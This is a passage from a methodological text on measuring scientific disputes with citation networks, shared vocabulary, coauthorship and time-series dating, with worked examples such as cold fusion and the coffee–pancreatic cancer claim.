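Bruggeman and colleagues wanted to represent such citations as negative links, in what is called a *signed network*, and extended modularity to allow for them. There are several ways to do this. A simple one calculates modularity separately for the positive and the negative links and then subtracts:

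signed Q = (positive share of links × Q for positive links) − (negative share × Q for negative links).

Camps should have positive links inside them and negative links between them, and both raise the signed score. In the example of two triangles with four joining links, ordinary modularity was 0.10. If all four joining citations are hostile, the positive links form two separate triangles, which score 0.5. Half of the negative links would fall inside a triangle by chance, but none do, so they score −0.5. Weighting the two scores by each type's share of the ten links gives a signed score of 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × (−0.5), or 0.50. This suggests a completely divided network, whereas the ordinary score of 0.10 suggests a nearly integrated one.

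Real literatures have a much smaller share of hostile citations. If two camps are equally well connected and every hostile citation crosses the divide, the signed score exceeds the ordinary one by exactly the hostile share. With 2% hostile citations, a score of 0.30 would rise to 0.32, which would hardly affect a trend. But Bruggeman and colleagues found that a small proportion of negative links was enough to change the communities significantly. That is a serious problem for identifying the members of each camp, though less so for measuring the overall score.

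Shwed and Bearman replied that experts would have to label the citations, which was a strong practical objection in 2012. Classifiers and language models can now label citations without specialists in the dispute. Someone still has to define a hostile citation, though, and the labels are not yet reliable enough for this use. In the worked example for classifiers, more than half of the flags were wrong. Most of these errors would put minus signs on friendly citations inside the communities, weakening the pattern the signed network is supposed to show.

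The reply also exaggerates how far the original method avoids judgment. Someone has to choose the search terms and decide whether a flat curve reflects irrelevant criticism, and adams and Light had to interpret the most cited papers before they could tell what the consensus was. Still, the method reduces the number of judgments, and a reader can check most of those that remain, which is an advantage over asking a few experts for their opinion.

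### Communities in random networks

Peixoto (2021), in *Modularity maximization considered harmful*, explains why the null model in the formula fails to rule out divisions that arise by chance. The comparison with chance is fair if somebody chose the communities before looking at the links. But software searches the possible divisions for the one with the highest score, which is like testing many hypotheses and reporting only the one that worked.

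Peixoto generated random networks of 1,000 nodes, each with five links. Dividing the nodes into 15 groups at random gave a modularity near zero, as expected. Maximizing modularity gave a much higher score and 15 seemingly clear communities, although the networks had been generated without any. Peixoto then compared 263 real networks with randomized versions of themselves. The number of communities the method found in a real network correlated strongly with the number it found in its randomized version.

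The same method can miss real communities. In a connected network it can't find more than √(2L) of them, where L is again the number of links. It also tends to merge small groups with their neighbours, so a small group of dissenters could disappear. In one test it found 18 communities where there were 30. Very different divisions can also have almost the same score, so the communities found in any single run may be partly arbitrary.

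Peixoto considers modularity maximization a "red flag" in recent research. He recommends fitting a *stochastic block model* instead, in which the chance of a link between two papers depends on their groups, and adding groups only when the data justify them. Nakajima and colleagues found their communities this way and used modularity only to describe the result. They also redrew the citing papers at random 1,000 times for each window to see how much the modularity score depended on which papers were included.

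The criticism is most damaging to studies that interpret individual communities. Shwed and Bearman rely mainly on how the score changes, so their trend would still hold if chance contributed the same amount in every window. But that amount can change, as *Evaluating a European knowledge hub* illustrates with coauthors rather than citations.

 

Modularity among the researchers covered by *Evaluating a European knowledge hub on climate change in agriculture* fell from 0.85 in 2008–2010 to 0.76 in 2012–2014. In simulated random networks, it fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over the same period, so the excess over chance fell only from 0.58 to 0.56. Most of the fall therefore doesn't reflect a change in community structure. It probably happened because the number of links per author rose from about 3.5 to 5.3, and denser networks are harder to divide into separate communities. A citation network can also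 become denser when authors write longer reference lists, and dividing modularity by the logarithm of the number of papers doesn't correct for this.

Other measures of community strength can respond differently to the number of links. In *The backbone of science*, Jeong, Marinelli and colleagues (2026) used a language model to pick out the references that had given each paper a key idea or method, which kept only 16% to 27% of the links in the five fields they studied. The full networks scored higher than the reduced ones in every field on a related measure called robustness modularity. So if a database fills in missing references over the years, the trend in community strength may depend on the choice of measure.

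A better correction is to randomize each window's network and compute the score expected by chance. The researcher picks two citations, from A to B and from C to D, and swaps them so that A cites D and C cites B, skipping any swap that would make a paper cite a later one. After many swaps, every paper still has as many references and citations as before, but the communities are gone. The researcher then runs the same software on a few hundred such networks and subtracts their average score from the real one. This corrects for both the number of papers and the number of links, so the logarithm is unnecessary.

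Randomizing can't distinguish camps from specialties, because both are real communities. To tell them apart, someone has to code the positions of a sample of papers from each community. If 60% of the papers in one community and 58% in the other support the claim, the two are probably specialties. Shares of 90% and 15% would suggest camps.

If the researcher has coded every paper, it is simpler to calculate modularity for the groups of papers for and against the claim than for the communities the software finds. Because nobody chose these groups to maximize modularity, the score should be close to zero if authors cite without regard to position. A fall over time would mean that the two sides were citing each other more, though perhaps only to disagree. This method requires reading the papers, which Shwed and Bearman hoped to avoid, but that is manageable for a literature the size of the salt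 dispute.

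## Tracking literatures that split and merge

Modularity gives one score for each time window, so it can't show which groups of papers have joined or separated. To find out, a researcher has to match the communities in one window to those in the next. The software doesn't do this because it finds the communities in each window separately.

To track communities over time, the researcher has to match those in one window with those in the next. If the windows overlap, as 1990–1993 and 1991–1994 do, many papers belong to both, and the researcher can count how many papers two communities share. If the windows don't overlap, the researcher can compare references instead, because new papers still cite many of the same works as older ones. This is simplest in a co-citation network, where the nodes are the cited works and the same work can appear in every window.

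### Matching communities by overlap

The usual measure is the Jaccard index, or overlap:

overlap = items in both communities / items in either community.

Suppose one community has 100 references, and a community in the next window has 60, 50 of which are also in the first. Together they contain 110 different references (100 + 60 − 50), so their overlap is 50/110, or 0.45. Another new community has 50 references, 40 of them from the old one, so its overlap with the old community is 40/110, or 0.36.

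The researcher then sets a threshold and links every pair of communities that reaches it. *Rethinking Thematic Evolution in Science Mapping* (Aria, D'Aniello and colleagues, 2026) defines the possible events by counting these links. In a *continuation*, one earlier community has one successor, which has no other predecessor. In a *split*, an earlier community has two or more successors, and in a *merger*, a later community has two or more predecessors. A community with no predecessor is a *birth*, and one with no successor is a *death*.

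At a threshold of 0.3, the community of 100 references split in two. At 0.4, it continued as the community of 60, and the community of 50 counted as new. The same data can therefore show a field dividing or a stable field with a new neighbour, depending on the threshold. If the second community had shared 45 of the old references instead of 40, its overlap would have been 0.43, and both thresholds would have shown a split.

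Overlap can also misclassify small groups that split from large ones. Suppose the last 10 of the original 100 references form their own community. Its overlap is only 10/100, so it counts as a birth under both thresholds, although everything in it came from the old community. A small group of dissenters that breaks away could easily look like this. Dividing the shared items by the size of the smaller community avoids the problem, giving 83%, 80% and 100% for the three successors. But this measure can also link a tiny community to a huge one because they share two or three references, so it makes sense to calculate both.

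*Exploring and comparing temporal clustering methods* (Cambe, Grauwin and colleagues, 2020) matches communities almost without a threshold. It measures the similarity of two communities from neighbouring windows by how much modularity would rise if they were combined. Each community's best match in the previous window is its predecessor, and its best match in the next is its successor. Two communities that are each other's best match form a pair, and a chain of pairs is a "stream". If a community's predecessor has a different successor, there has been a split. If its successor has a different predecessor, there has been a merger. Under this rule, the example above would be a split regardless of the threshold. The drawback is that births become rare, because nearly every new community has a best match in the past.

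Most methods also assign each paper to only one community. *Quantifying the changing role of past publications* (2016) describes how to build timelines from yearly co-citation networks in which a paper can belong to several communities. This is useful for studying disputes, because both sides may cite the paper they are arguing about.

### One journal, two histories

Aria and colleagues object to matching by overlap alone because it treats all shared items as equally important. They study themes, or groups of keywords that often appear together, and give more weight to keywords that are central to a theme. If two of a theme's ten keywords survive and hold half of its total centrality, the overlap is 20% by simple count but 50% when weighted. They average the weighted figure with a second score, which is high when the shared keywords are central to both the old theme and the new one.

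The idea is sensible, but the second score will make large, evenly balanced themes look less continuous than small ones built around a few words. By the formula, a theme of 25 equally central keywords that carried over unchanged would score only 0.2 out of 1. The rule for drawing links is also a problem, because it accepts both any pair above the threshold and each theme's closest few successors, however weak the match. If "few" means two or more, nearly every theme will appear to split.

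They tested the method on 1,400 articles from the *Journal of Informetrics*, and ran an older program, SciMAT, on the same articles.

| Themes found by | 2007–2012 (288 articles) | 2013–2018 (417 articles) | 2019–2025 (695 articles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 18 | 12 | 9 |
| SciMAT | 7 | 14 | 14 |

One method showed the journal's subject matter consolidating, while the other showed it fragmenting. Aria and colleagues think the methods capture different aspects of the journal's development. A simpler explanation is that the number of communities depends mostly on the software. The two programs find communities differently, so their results already differed before either program matched communities across periods, and many of SciMAT's themes rested on a single core article. Researchers should at least check that a second program gives the same result before claiming that a field is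 breaking up.

### Telling real changes from noise

In *Mapping Change in Large Networks* (2010), Martin Rosvall and Carl Bergstrom proposed a test for whether a community is real or an accident of the data. They used a *bootstrap*, which means generating many slightly different versions of a dataset to see which results appear consistently. Their network consisted of about 7,000 journals, linked by how many times each cited each of the others. They replaced every count with a random number drawn from a Poisson distribution with that count as its average, so a count of 100 would usually become a number between 80 and 120. Then they searched for communities again, and repeated the process many times.

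For each community in the original network, they identified a reliable core, the largest set of journals that stayed together in at least 95% of the new versions. They also checked whether each core stayed separate from the cores of other communities in 95% of versions. If two cores did not, the boundary between their communities was uncertain, and a later "merger" might mean very little.

They presented the results in *alluvial diagrams*, named after the branching streams of a river delta. Each time window is a column of blocks, one for each community, with taller blocks for larger communities. Bands connect each block to the blocks where its members end up in the next column, so a split appears as bands leaving one block for several, and a merger as bands from several blocks entering one. Darker shading marks the reliable cores.

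The diagram for roughly the decade to 2007 shows neuroscience becoming a separate discipline. Its journals had belonged to communities dominated by molecular and cell biology, neurology and psychology. By 2007 they formed a single community, one of the largest in science. This was both a split and a merger, and it didn't require any disagreement, because it happened when neuroscientists began to cite one another more than they cited their old disciplines.

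The Poisson version of the bootstrap works well for journals, which cite each other hundreds of times. It is less suitable for individual papers, because a single citation would vanish in 37% of the new versions. For papers, it is better to redraw the sample of citing papers, then repeat both the search for communities and the matching. The researcher can then report how often the split appears. In the example above, where five references made the difference between a split and a birth, the split would probably appear in some versions and not in others.

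*Revealing evolutions in dynamical networks* (Morini, Flandrin and colleagues, 2017) criticizes the practice of slicing time into windows and finding communities in each one independently. Very different divisions of a network can score almost equally well, so a minor change in the data can make the software switch from one to another, which looks like a major event on a flow diagram. The paper includes Rosvall and Bergstrom in this criticism, which is a little unfair, since their bootstrap was designed to catch this kind of noise. But the bootstrap tests each window separately, while Morini and colleagues also use the windows on either side.

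Suppose two communities are separate in 1993, form one community in 1994 and are separate again in 1995. The researcher compares the 1993 communities with those of 1995. If each 1993 community closely matches a different 1995 community, the two lines of research probably never joined, and the software should split the 1994 community in two. Otherwise, it should keep the merger. The same comparison can show whether to rejoin a community that splits for only one window.

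Their test case was wavelets, a technique for analysing signals and images that mathematicians, physicists and engineers developed together from the 1980s. They collected about 6,500 publications by 83 key researchers and used four-year windows that moved forward a year at a time. The procedure split 12 communities and merged another 12, which together held about 10% of the articles. In one case, the software had joined a mathematical line of work with an engineering one in 1994, although the two had been distinct for 20 years.

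The rule itself defines which events count as false, so the 24 corrections are not an error rate. The procedure also favours eventful histories, because it produces several possible histories and picks the one with the highest "complexity" score, which rewards lasting splits and mergers and penalizes brief ones. Because the rule needs later windows, it can't correct the most recent ones, which are usually the ones people most want to know about in an ongoing dispute.

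Brief mergers may also be real. In *Knowledge Evolution*, Liu (2019) traced communities from year to year in the journals of the American Physical Society and found two fields that repeatedly merged and split around 1995. Liu connects these events with breakthroughs such as Bose–Einstein condensation, in which extremely cold atoms begin to behave as a single object. A rule that removes short-lived mergers might well have deleted this episode, so someone has to look at the papers to decide whether a brief merger is noise.

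Liu also tried to predict what would happen to each field the following year. Liu could reliably predict mergers but not splits, probably because two fields start to share references before they merge. Forecasting from citations alone that a literature is about to divide therefore looks difficult.

### Working with historians

Cambe and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier wavelets study, checked their streams against a history of the field that one of them, the wavelets expert Patrick Flandrin, had drawn up by hand. On average, a stream shared 87% of its articles with the most similar stream in his history. The figure was 75% when they instead found communities once, in all the years combined. This simpler method put most of Flandrin's own papers in one stream, while the new one divided them among three topics he recognized.

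For publications from the École Normale Supérieure de Lyon, where most groups worked on unrelated subjects, the two methods matched a list of the school's laboratories about equally well (89% and 86%). So matching windows seems useful mainly when communities interact, as they do in a dispute. The wavelets comparison is encouraging, but it relies on one expert who was also an author of the method. Cambe and colleagues acknowledge that his history is subjective.

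In *Temporalities in the spread of knowledge*, Vogl and Lalli (2025) involve historians from the beginning. They find co-citation communities that extend over time, discuss them with historians who know the subject, and revise the analysis in response. They then follow how central particular people or institutions were to each community as it developed. Their example is the role of the Max Planck Society, a German research organization, in astrophysics. They consult historians because people usually define a field's boundaries in retrospect, and its leading figures may have disagreed about them at the time.

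The researchers may keep adjusting the settings until the map shows what the historians already believed. This risk matters more for a map of a dispute than for a map of astrophysics as a whole, because a historian may sympathize with one side. A reasonable precaution is to keep every version and ask a second historian, who hasn't seen any of them before, to choose between them.

### Specialties that look like camps

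Even a split that passes all these tests may have nothing to do with disagreement. The clearest case is the HIV/AIDS study mentioned earlier, adams and Light's *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields*, which linked 16,907 items from two journals, *AIDS* and *JAIDS*, by the references they shared. It found that modularity rose from 1988 to 2008, which on its own might suggest that HIV researchers were dividing into hostile groups.

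The journals' own labels suggest that the researchers were instead separating by discipline. From the late 1990s, the journals marked most articles as basic science, clinical science, or social and epidemiological science. Each of the three largest communities consisted mainly of articles with one of these labels. The flow diagram also shows that later rearrangements seldom crossed from one label to another.

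Modularity dropped sharply at about the time the labels appeared. Adams and Light attribute the drop to a smaller number of communities, not to weaker divisions between them. It is unclear whether the labels caused the drop. The study's text dates the labels to 1999, but its captions date both the labels and the drop to 1998. Each window reached back four years, so only a minority of the papers in the first affected window could have carried a label. Something else may also have changed, such as the way the database recorded references.

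Adams and Light also used software to sort the abstracts into 30 topics by their wording, and checked which communities each topic appeared in. Seventeen topics were concentrated in one community. Eleven were over-represented in two or more, and the other two, including one about research methods, were spread fairly evenly.

This is a useful first test for disputes. Two communities that write about different topics, as vaccine developers and sociologists mostly do, are specialties, but two that write about the same topic and rely on different literature could be camps. For example, studies of whether patients take their antiretroviral drugs as prescribed were spread over two communities. That could still reflect two disciplines that don't read each other's work, so the next step is to read the papers on the shared topic and code their positions, but the test greatly reduces how many papers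 someone has to read.

### Shared vocabulary

Fields that join may also start to use the same words. Evans, Gomez and McFarland (2016), in *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text*, went further and used vocabulary to measure consensus. They reasoned that researchers who agree on their theories and methods will concentrate on a small set of terms, while competing schools will each use their own. Their measure applies Shannon entropy, introduced earlier for positions, to words:

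consensus = 1 − (entropy of the words used / highest possible entropy).

A field that uses four words equally often scores 0. If one word makes up 70% of the text and the other three make up 10% each, the entropy is 1.36 bits out of a possible 2, so the score is 0.32.

Evans and colleagues calculated this for titles and abstracts from eight disciplines, using 167,959 articles published from 1991 to 2011. The natural sciences scored higher than the social sciences, and the disciplines fell roughly in the usual order from "hard" to "soft". From one three-year period to the next, more of the vocabulary turned over in the natural sciences, but the most common words were more stable. They interpret this as a settled core surrounded by rapid discovery.

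This score has a serious flaw as a measure of agreement. Researchers who disagree about whether coffee causes pancreatic cancer all write about coffee, the pancreas and cancer, so a fierce dispute about that one question would score high. Once they settle it and move on to a range of new questions, their vocabulary should become more varied and the score should fall. The score is better described as a measure of how focused a field is.

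The consensus score also tends to rise with the amount of text, because a larger sample contains more rare words, which raise the highest possible entropy faster than the actual entropy. In the last period, the physics sample had 983,417 words and the sociology sample 58,416. Evans and colleagues got similar results with broader samples, but using the same number of words for each discipline would be a more direct check. Otherwise, a literature would appear to be reaching consensus simply because it was growing.

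They also acknowledge that one word can have several meanings. "Culture" means something different to a sociologist than to a biologist growing cells. They argue that the surrounding words usually reveal the difference, and scores based on two-word phrases correlated at 0.94 with the original consensus scores. This is reassuring for whole disciplines, but in a single dispute, the two sides may use a key term differently while the rest of their vocabulary is nearly identical.

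For tracking two communities, the more useful tool is *cosine similarity*, which Evans and colleagues used to compare periods. It is 0 if two texts have no words in common and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions:

similarity = sum of (count in A × count in B) / (√sum of squared counts in A × √sum of squared counts in B).

Suppose one community uses "coffee" 8 times and "smoking" 6 times, while another uses "coffee" 8 times and "caffeine" 6 times. The similarity is 64 / (10 × 10), or 0.64. If the second community also began to discuss smoking, the similarity would rise. That would be a sign that both were now considering the same explanation, though they might still disagree about it.

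### Collaboration

Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008), in *The dynamics of scientific discovery*, looked for signs of merging in coauthorship. In each of eight fields, they linked any two authors who had written a paper together in that field. A young field consists of many small, separate groups of coauthors. As most of the fields developed, these groups joined until a majority of authors belonged to a *giant component*, a network in which a chain of coauthors connects any two people.

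The number of links also grew faster than the number of authors, following the rule

links = A × authors^α,

where A is a constant for each field. If α is 1, the average number of coauthors stays the same as the field grows. If it is above 1, the average rises.

| Field | Publications | α | Change in links per author when the number of authors doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 5,135 | 1.38 | +30% |
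| String theory | 9,766 | 1.36 | +28% |
| Cosmic strings | 2,443 | 1.21 | +16% |
| Quantum computing | 8,946 | 1.21 | +16% |
| Carbon nanotubes | 30,521 | 1.17 | +13% |
| Scrapie and prions | 11,074 | 1.12 | +9% |
| H5N1 influenza | 604 | 1.05 | +4% |
| Cold fusion | 871 | 0.99 | −1% |

Cold fusion is the claim that nuclear fusion can happen near room temperature. It became famous after experiments in Utah in 1989, but no one found solid proof that it works. Hundreds of papers followed, yet the authors remained in small, separate groups. Bettencourt and Kaiser think this is because the groups never shared a set of concepts or techniques.

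This is a plausible explanation, but cold fusion is the only failed field in the study. Its exponent is also hard to distinguish from that of H5N1 influenza, a real disease, given the margins of error (0.02 and 0.03). Bettencourt and Kaiser suggest that researchers studied H5N1 because of the threat of a pandemic, without needing new ideas of their own. If so, a low exponent could indicate either a doubtful claim or ordinary research on an urgent problem. They also note that enormous collections, such as all US patents, can form a giant component without being a single field, so they consider a giant component probably necessary for a breakthrough but not sufficient.

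Team size can also produce part of the pattern. A paper with three authors creates three links, or one per author, while a paper with six creates 15, or 2.5 per author. If teams grow over the years, α will exceed 1 even if no one works with another group.

The biggest limitation for studying disputes is that the links are permanent. Two people who wrote together in 1985 and then fell out would still count as connected in 2005, so this kind of map shows groups joining far better than separating. Using only the papers from each time window would fix this. Even then, a giant component doesn't imply agreement. String theorists are among the most closely connected authors in the table, yet their theory remains disputed. To learn whether two camps are coming together rather than just growing, a researcher needs to know each author's position and count the papers that people from opposite sides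 write together. This approach also suits the divide between AI safety and AI ethics.

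## Dating when a dispute settles

Most of the measures described so far can give one value a year, such as the share of citing sentences that dispute a claim. To say when a dispute ended, a researcher has to turn such a series into a date. Suppose the yearly shares are:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputing sentences | 8% | 9% | 8% | 7% | 4% | 3% | 3% | 2% | 3% | 2% |

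The dispute evidently died down around the middle of the decade, but there are several defensible dates for its end.

### Thresholds and change-points

The simplest method is a *threshold* that must hold for several years, such as "at most 3% for three years in a row". Years 6 to 8 are the first to meet this rule, so settlement starts in year 6, although nobody can confirm it until year 8 ends. Requiring three years prevents a single quiet year from counting as settlement.

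The settlement date depends heavily on the cutoff. At 4%, settlement would start in year 5, and at 2% it would never happen. No cutoff suits every literature, because normal rates of disagreement differ between fields. False flags also limit how low the cutoff can be. The classifier in the earlier example has a specificity of 98%, so it would flag about 2% of sentences even if nobody disagreed. It therefore makes sense to base the cutoff on the rate that the same software finds for an undisputed claim in the same field.

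Chance is another reason not to set the cutoff too low. With 300 citing sentences a year, a 3% cutoff is nine sentences. If the true rate stayed at exactly 3%, there would be ten or more in about 40% of years, and only about one three-year period in five would stay within the cutoff every year.

A *change-point* method instead finds the split that best divides the series into two levels. For each possible split, the researcher averages the values on either side, squares each year's distance from the average for its side, and adds up the squares; the split with the lowest total fits best.

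| New level starts in | Average before | Average after | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 4 | 8.3% | 3.4% | 18.4 |
| Year 5 | 8.0% | 2.8% | 4.8 |
| Year 6 | 7.2% | 2.6% | 16.0 |

With no split, the total sum of squares is 68.9. The best split starts the new level in year 5, a year earlier than the threshold rule does. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) describes such methods as combining a cost function, a search method and a constraint on the number of changes. Here the cost is the sum of squares, the search tries all nine splits, and the constraint is one change.

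This method finds a best split in any series, even if there was no sudden change. If disagreement fell by one point every year from 10% to 1%, the new level would start in year 6, although the decline was no faster then. Fitting a straight line is a useful comparison. In the worked series, the best line leaves a sum of squares of 10.4, more than twice what the best split leaves, so a sudden drop describes the data better than a steady decline.

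Year 5 is the right date for explaining why authors stopped disputing the claim, though the cause probably came a year or two earlier, because papers take time to write and publish. Year 6 is better for measuring how long disagreement has been low, provided the cutoff is defensible. The end of year 8 is the relevant date for judging whether a textbook author or a government should already have treated the question as settled.

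### Disputes that are still open

Estimating how long disputes usually last requires data on many disputes, some of which will still be open when the data end. *Survival analysis*, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live, can include these open disputes without assuming when they will end.

Suppose three disputes settled after 4, 6 and 10 years, and two more are still open after 8 and 12 years. Leaving out the open ones gives a median of 6 years, which is too short because the longest disputes are the most likely to be missing. The Kaplan–Meier method includes each dispute for as long as it was observed. After 4 years, one of the five disputes settles, so 80% remain open. After 6 years, one of the remaining four settles, leaving 60%. The dispute last observed at 8 years then drops out. After 10 years, one of the two disputes still under observation settles, which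 halves the open share to 30%. The median is therefore 10 years, when the open share first falls below half.

In *Contested Citations*, Yang, Costas and colleagues (2025) applied survival analysis to disputes over publications on Wikipedia. They counted a dispute when at least two editors added or removed the same publication three or more times within seven days. Their data included 3,514 disputed publications and about 1.1 million undisputed ones. They used a *Cox model*, which estimates how much a characteristic raises or lowers the rate at which an event happens among cases where it hasn't happened yet. The rate of disputes was 45% higher for free-to-read publications.

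However, this analysis measures the time until a publication's first dispute, not how long disputes take to settle. Its result is also doubtful because the study covered only Wikipedia articles created since 2018, so a paper from 1980 could not enter a recorded dispute until it was about 38 years old. Free-to-read papers tend to be newer, and the Cox model did not adjust for publication year, so they would probably seem to attract disputes sooner even if editors treated them the same as paywalled papers. A study of settlement can go wrong in the same way if its database begins in, say, 1998, because it will miss short disputes that ended before then but include long ones that were still open.

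Yang and colleagues analysed the length of disputes separately and found a median of less than a day in nearly every field. They acknowledge that unresolved arguments may move to an article's talk page, so the median can't be read as the time editors need to agree.

Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, provide a closer model for studying settlement. They measured how long editors took to remove a citation to a retracted paper or add a warning in the text, counting from when the paper was both retracted and cited. A correction counted only if it lasted, apart from reversals of up to three revisions, which serves the same purpose as requiring three quiet years. About 72% of the 1,181 citations they identified needed such a correction, and many still lacked one when the data ended in October 2024. The median time to correction was 1,344 days (about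 3.7 years), and editors tended to be slower when the paper had many academic citations.

One could measure the length of a scientific dispute from the first paper to contest a claim to the first year of a run that meets the threshold. Comparing lengths would require measuring dozens of disputes in the same way, and nobody seems to have done that on such a scale. The comparison would not make the date for any single dispute more accurate, but it could show whether, for example, disputes with large sums of money at stake take longer to settle.

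### Checking a date against outside events

Official reports are the most obvious check on when a dispute settled, but they can come early or late. A government may need an answer before researchers have finished arguing, while a standing committee may not return to a subject for decades. IARC changed its rating of coffee 30 years after the team that originally linked coffee to pancreatic cancer had backed away from that claim.

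The US Department of Energy published an early, largely negative report on cold fusion in November 1989, eight months after the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced their results. Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026) discuss several possible closing dates for the dispute in *Gatekeeping*. The physicist David Goodstein thought the matter was over for practical purposes by May 1, after critics spoke at a meeting of the American Physical Society. According to a biography of the physicist Julian Schwinger, most people had rejected the claim by that summer. But in October, supporters and skeptics were still comparing results at a workshop co-sponsored by the National Science Foundation. The November report began with a preamble according to which it was not yet possible "to state categorically" that all the claims had been proved or disproved. The department's panel had accepted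 this text to stop its co-chair, Norman Ramsey, from resigning.

*Gatekeeping* was written partly by researchers in the field that grew out of cold fusion, who have an interest in showing that the verdict was hasty. But the workshop and the preamble are on record, and they make May 1 look too early. The publication counts suggest an even later date. Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, used a specialist bibliography that lists 246 publications for 1989 and 320 for 1990, so the literature peaked in the year after the official report. Many of the later papers may have reported failures to find fusion, but Ackermann did not sort them by position.

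Textbooks usually lag behind the settlement of a dispute because an author has to notice the change and then prepare a new edition. They can also copy one another's mistakes, as the textbooks that misled Watson did. Comparing successive editions of the same book is more useful than finding the first book that states the claim, since its author may have taken a side early.

An outside event is a reliable check only if the researcher chooses it before seeing the series. When there are half a dozen reports and textbooks to pick from, nearly any date will be close to one of them. A report can also lower the disagreement rate directly, if authors start citing it instead of arguing the point. The two dates would then match even if few people had changed their minds.

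### Claims that no longer need a citation

Once researchers accept a claim, they may use it without citing anyone, as they do with the double helix. Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, looked for this across physics. Their software used the wording around citations to identify catchphrases that point almost exclusively to one or a few founding papers. "Quantum discord" qualifies, but "quantum mechanics" is too general. They then searched full texts and found 343 topics where papers used a catchphrase without citing the founding work. On average, the chance that a paper mentioning a topic also cited its founding work fell by about 20% over 20 years.

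Much of this was a change in which works authors cited. For most of the topics examined in detail, around 60% of the papers that didn't cite the founding work cited a review, book or other source that did. When Meng and colleagues included these indirect citations, the share of papers crediting the founding work rose over time.

Uncited use also shows familiarity more than acceptance. Some physicists still dispute cosmological inflation, the theory that the universe expanded extremely fast in its first moments. Yet the 1981 paper that introduced the theory has, by a rough estimate, 8.8 uncited mentions for every citation.

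In *The Development of Facticity*, a Stanford student project, Du, Sui and Sun propose that a successful idea is first disputed and heavily cited, then widely used with fewer citations, and finally moved into textbooks. One of their examples is Ricci flow, an equation that gradually smooths the shape of a geometric space. After 2008, papers mentioning it increasingly outnumbered papers citing the 1982 paper that introduced it. But Ricci flow is a mathematical tool, so its growing popularity is weak evidence of how disputes end. A larger version of the project by Du, Sui and colleagues tracks the ratio of mentions to citations for keywords in 65 million papers. This ratio could help find candidates for closer study, but it is also weak evidence of how disputes end.

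For a disputed claim, a better method is to sample sentences from each year that state or use the claim, with or without citations, and record how the author treats it. An author who writes "Because coffee does not cause pancreatic cancer, we did not adjust for it" treats the answer as known, while one who writes "It remains unclear whether coffee causes pancreatic cancer" treats it as open. The reader also has to record which answer the author assumes, because people mention rejected claims without citations too, as when they call a dubious result "another cold fusion".

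### False signs of settlement

A chapter in *Scientific Controversies* distinguishes closure, as an outcome, from the processes that lead to it. This distinction is useful because the disagreement rate can fall for reasons that have little to do with agreement, such as writing tools that soften criticism.

The rate of dispute is harder to estimate when the literature shrinks. In one of Ackermann's two cases, cold fusion, publications fell from 320 in 1990 to 20 in 2001. If none of 20 papers disputes a claim, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, so the rate should be reported with the yearly number of papers. The researcher can also look up the people who used to dispute the claim. If they now accept it in print, that is good evidence of settlement, but if they have retired or changed subject, the question may have been abandoned. A literature can also disappear because researchers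 have settled the question, as happened in Ackermann's other case, polywater, a supposed new form of water that turned out to be contaminated. Publications on it fell from 132 in 1970 to 5 in 1974, the last year with any.

Dissenters may also move to other journals. In 1989, physics and general science journals published 41% of the cold fusion papers in Ackermann's main sample, and nuclear science and technology journals published 16%. In 2001, nuclear science and technology journals published 13 of the 17 papers, and physics and general science journals published none. A search limited to physics and general science journals would have shown the subject disappearing.

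A dispute may move out of journals. The physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves, and by about 1975 nearly all other physicists had rejected the claim. In *Tantalus and the Aliens*, Collins (1999) found that they then mostly ignored his papers in print but kept arguing with him at conferences and in less formal settings. In *Surviving Closure*, Collins (2000) reported that Weber's approach survived for a quarter of a century after most scientists had stopped accepting its findings. Researchers can check whether a dispute has moved by following known dissenters by name through preprints, conference proceedings and journals outside the main indexes.

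A dispute can also appear settled when researchers rename their topic or move on to another question without answering the first. By the early 2000s, for example, cold fusion researchers were writing about "low energy nuclear reactions", and a search for "cold fusion" could miss their papers. *Drift Inspector* (Karimov, Ostarkov and colleagues, 2026) describes software that could help detect such changes. A language model extracts what each abstract claims to contribute, leaving out background and motivation, and the software groups these claims across years. Applied to papers from a major language-processing conference, it showed a shift from traditional tasks to subjects such as reasoning, which was less clear in keyword counts.

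A sharp fall in the number of papers addressing a disputed question can mean that the dispute has settled or that researchers have lost interest. Reading some of the later papers can help distinguish the two. After a settlement, at least some of them should rely on the answer. If researchers have just lost interest, later papers will seldom need to assume either answer.

Finally, the people publishing in a field may change without anyone changing their mind. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied fields after eminent life scientists died prematurely. The dead scientists' collaborators published less in the field, while outsiders published more and drew on different earlier work. An earlier version of the paper covers 452 deaths and reports an average increase of 8.6% among outsiders. The study did not measure disagreement, but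 a dispute could easily fade this way without anyone being persuaded.

Calculating the rate of dispute separately for authors who published both before and after a drop shows whether it came from people changing their minds or from turnover. Suppose the share of papers disputing a claim falls from 40% to 20%. Continuing authors write 40% of the later papers, and their rate falls only from 40% to 38%. Newcomers write the rest, and their rate is 8%. Nearly all of the fall then comes from turnover. This may still be a settlement, since the claim is no longer seriously disputed in the literature, but it would be wrong to say that the evidence persuaded the opponents.

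### Reopening

A settled question can reopen. In the superconductivity study by Cheng and colleagues, crystal vibrations lost their dominance as an explanation after physicists discovered the cuprates in the late 1980s. A 1970s settlement date for the claim that vibrations explain all superconductors would have held only until that discovery, but the same date might still stand for a claim limited to superconductors made of a single element. Narrow claims are less likely to reopen because new discoveries often fall outside them.

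The dating method also has to allow for disputes that reopen. Suppose the worked series continues with 6%, 7% and 8% in years 11 to 13. A change-point method limited to one split would still place it at year 5 and miss the reopening. Allowing a second split, at year 11, reduces the sum of squares from 41.6 to 6.8.

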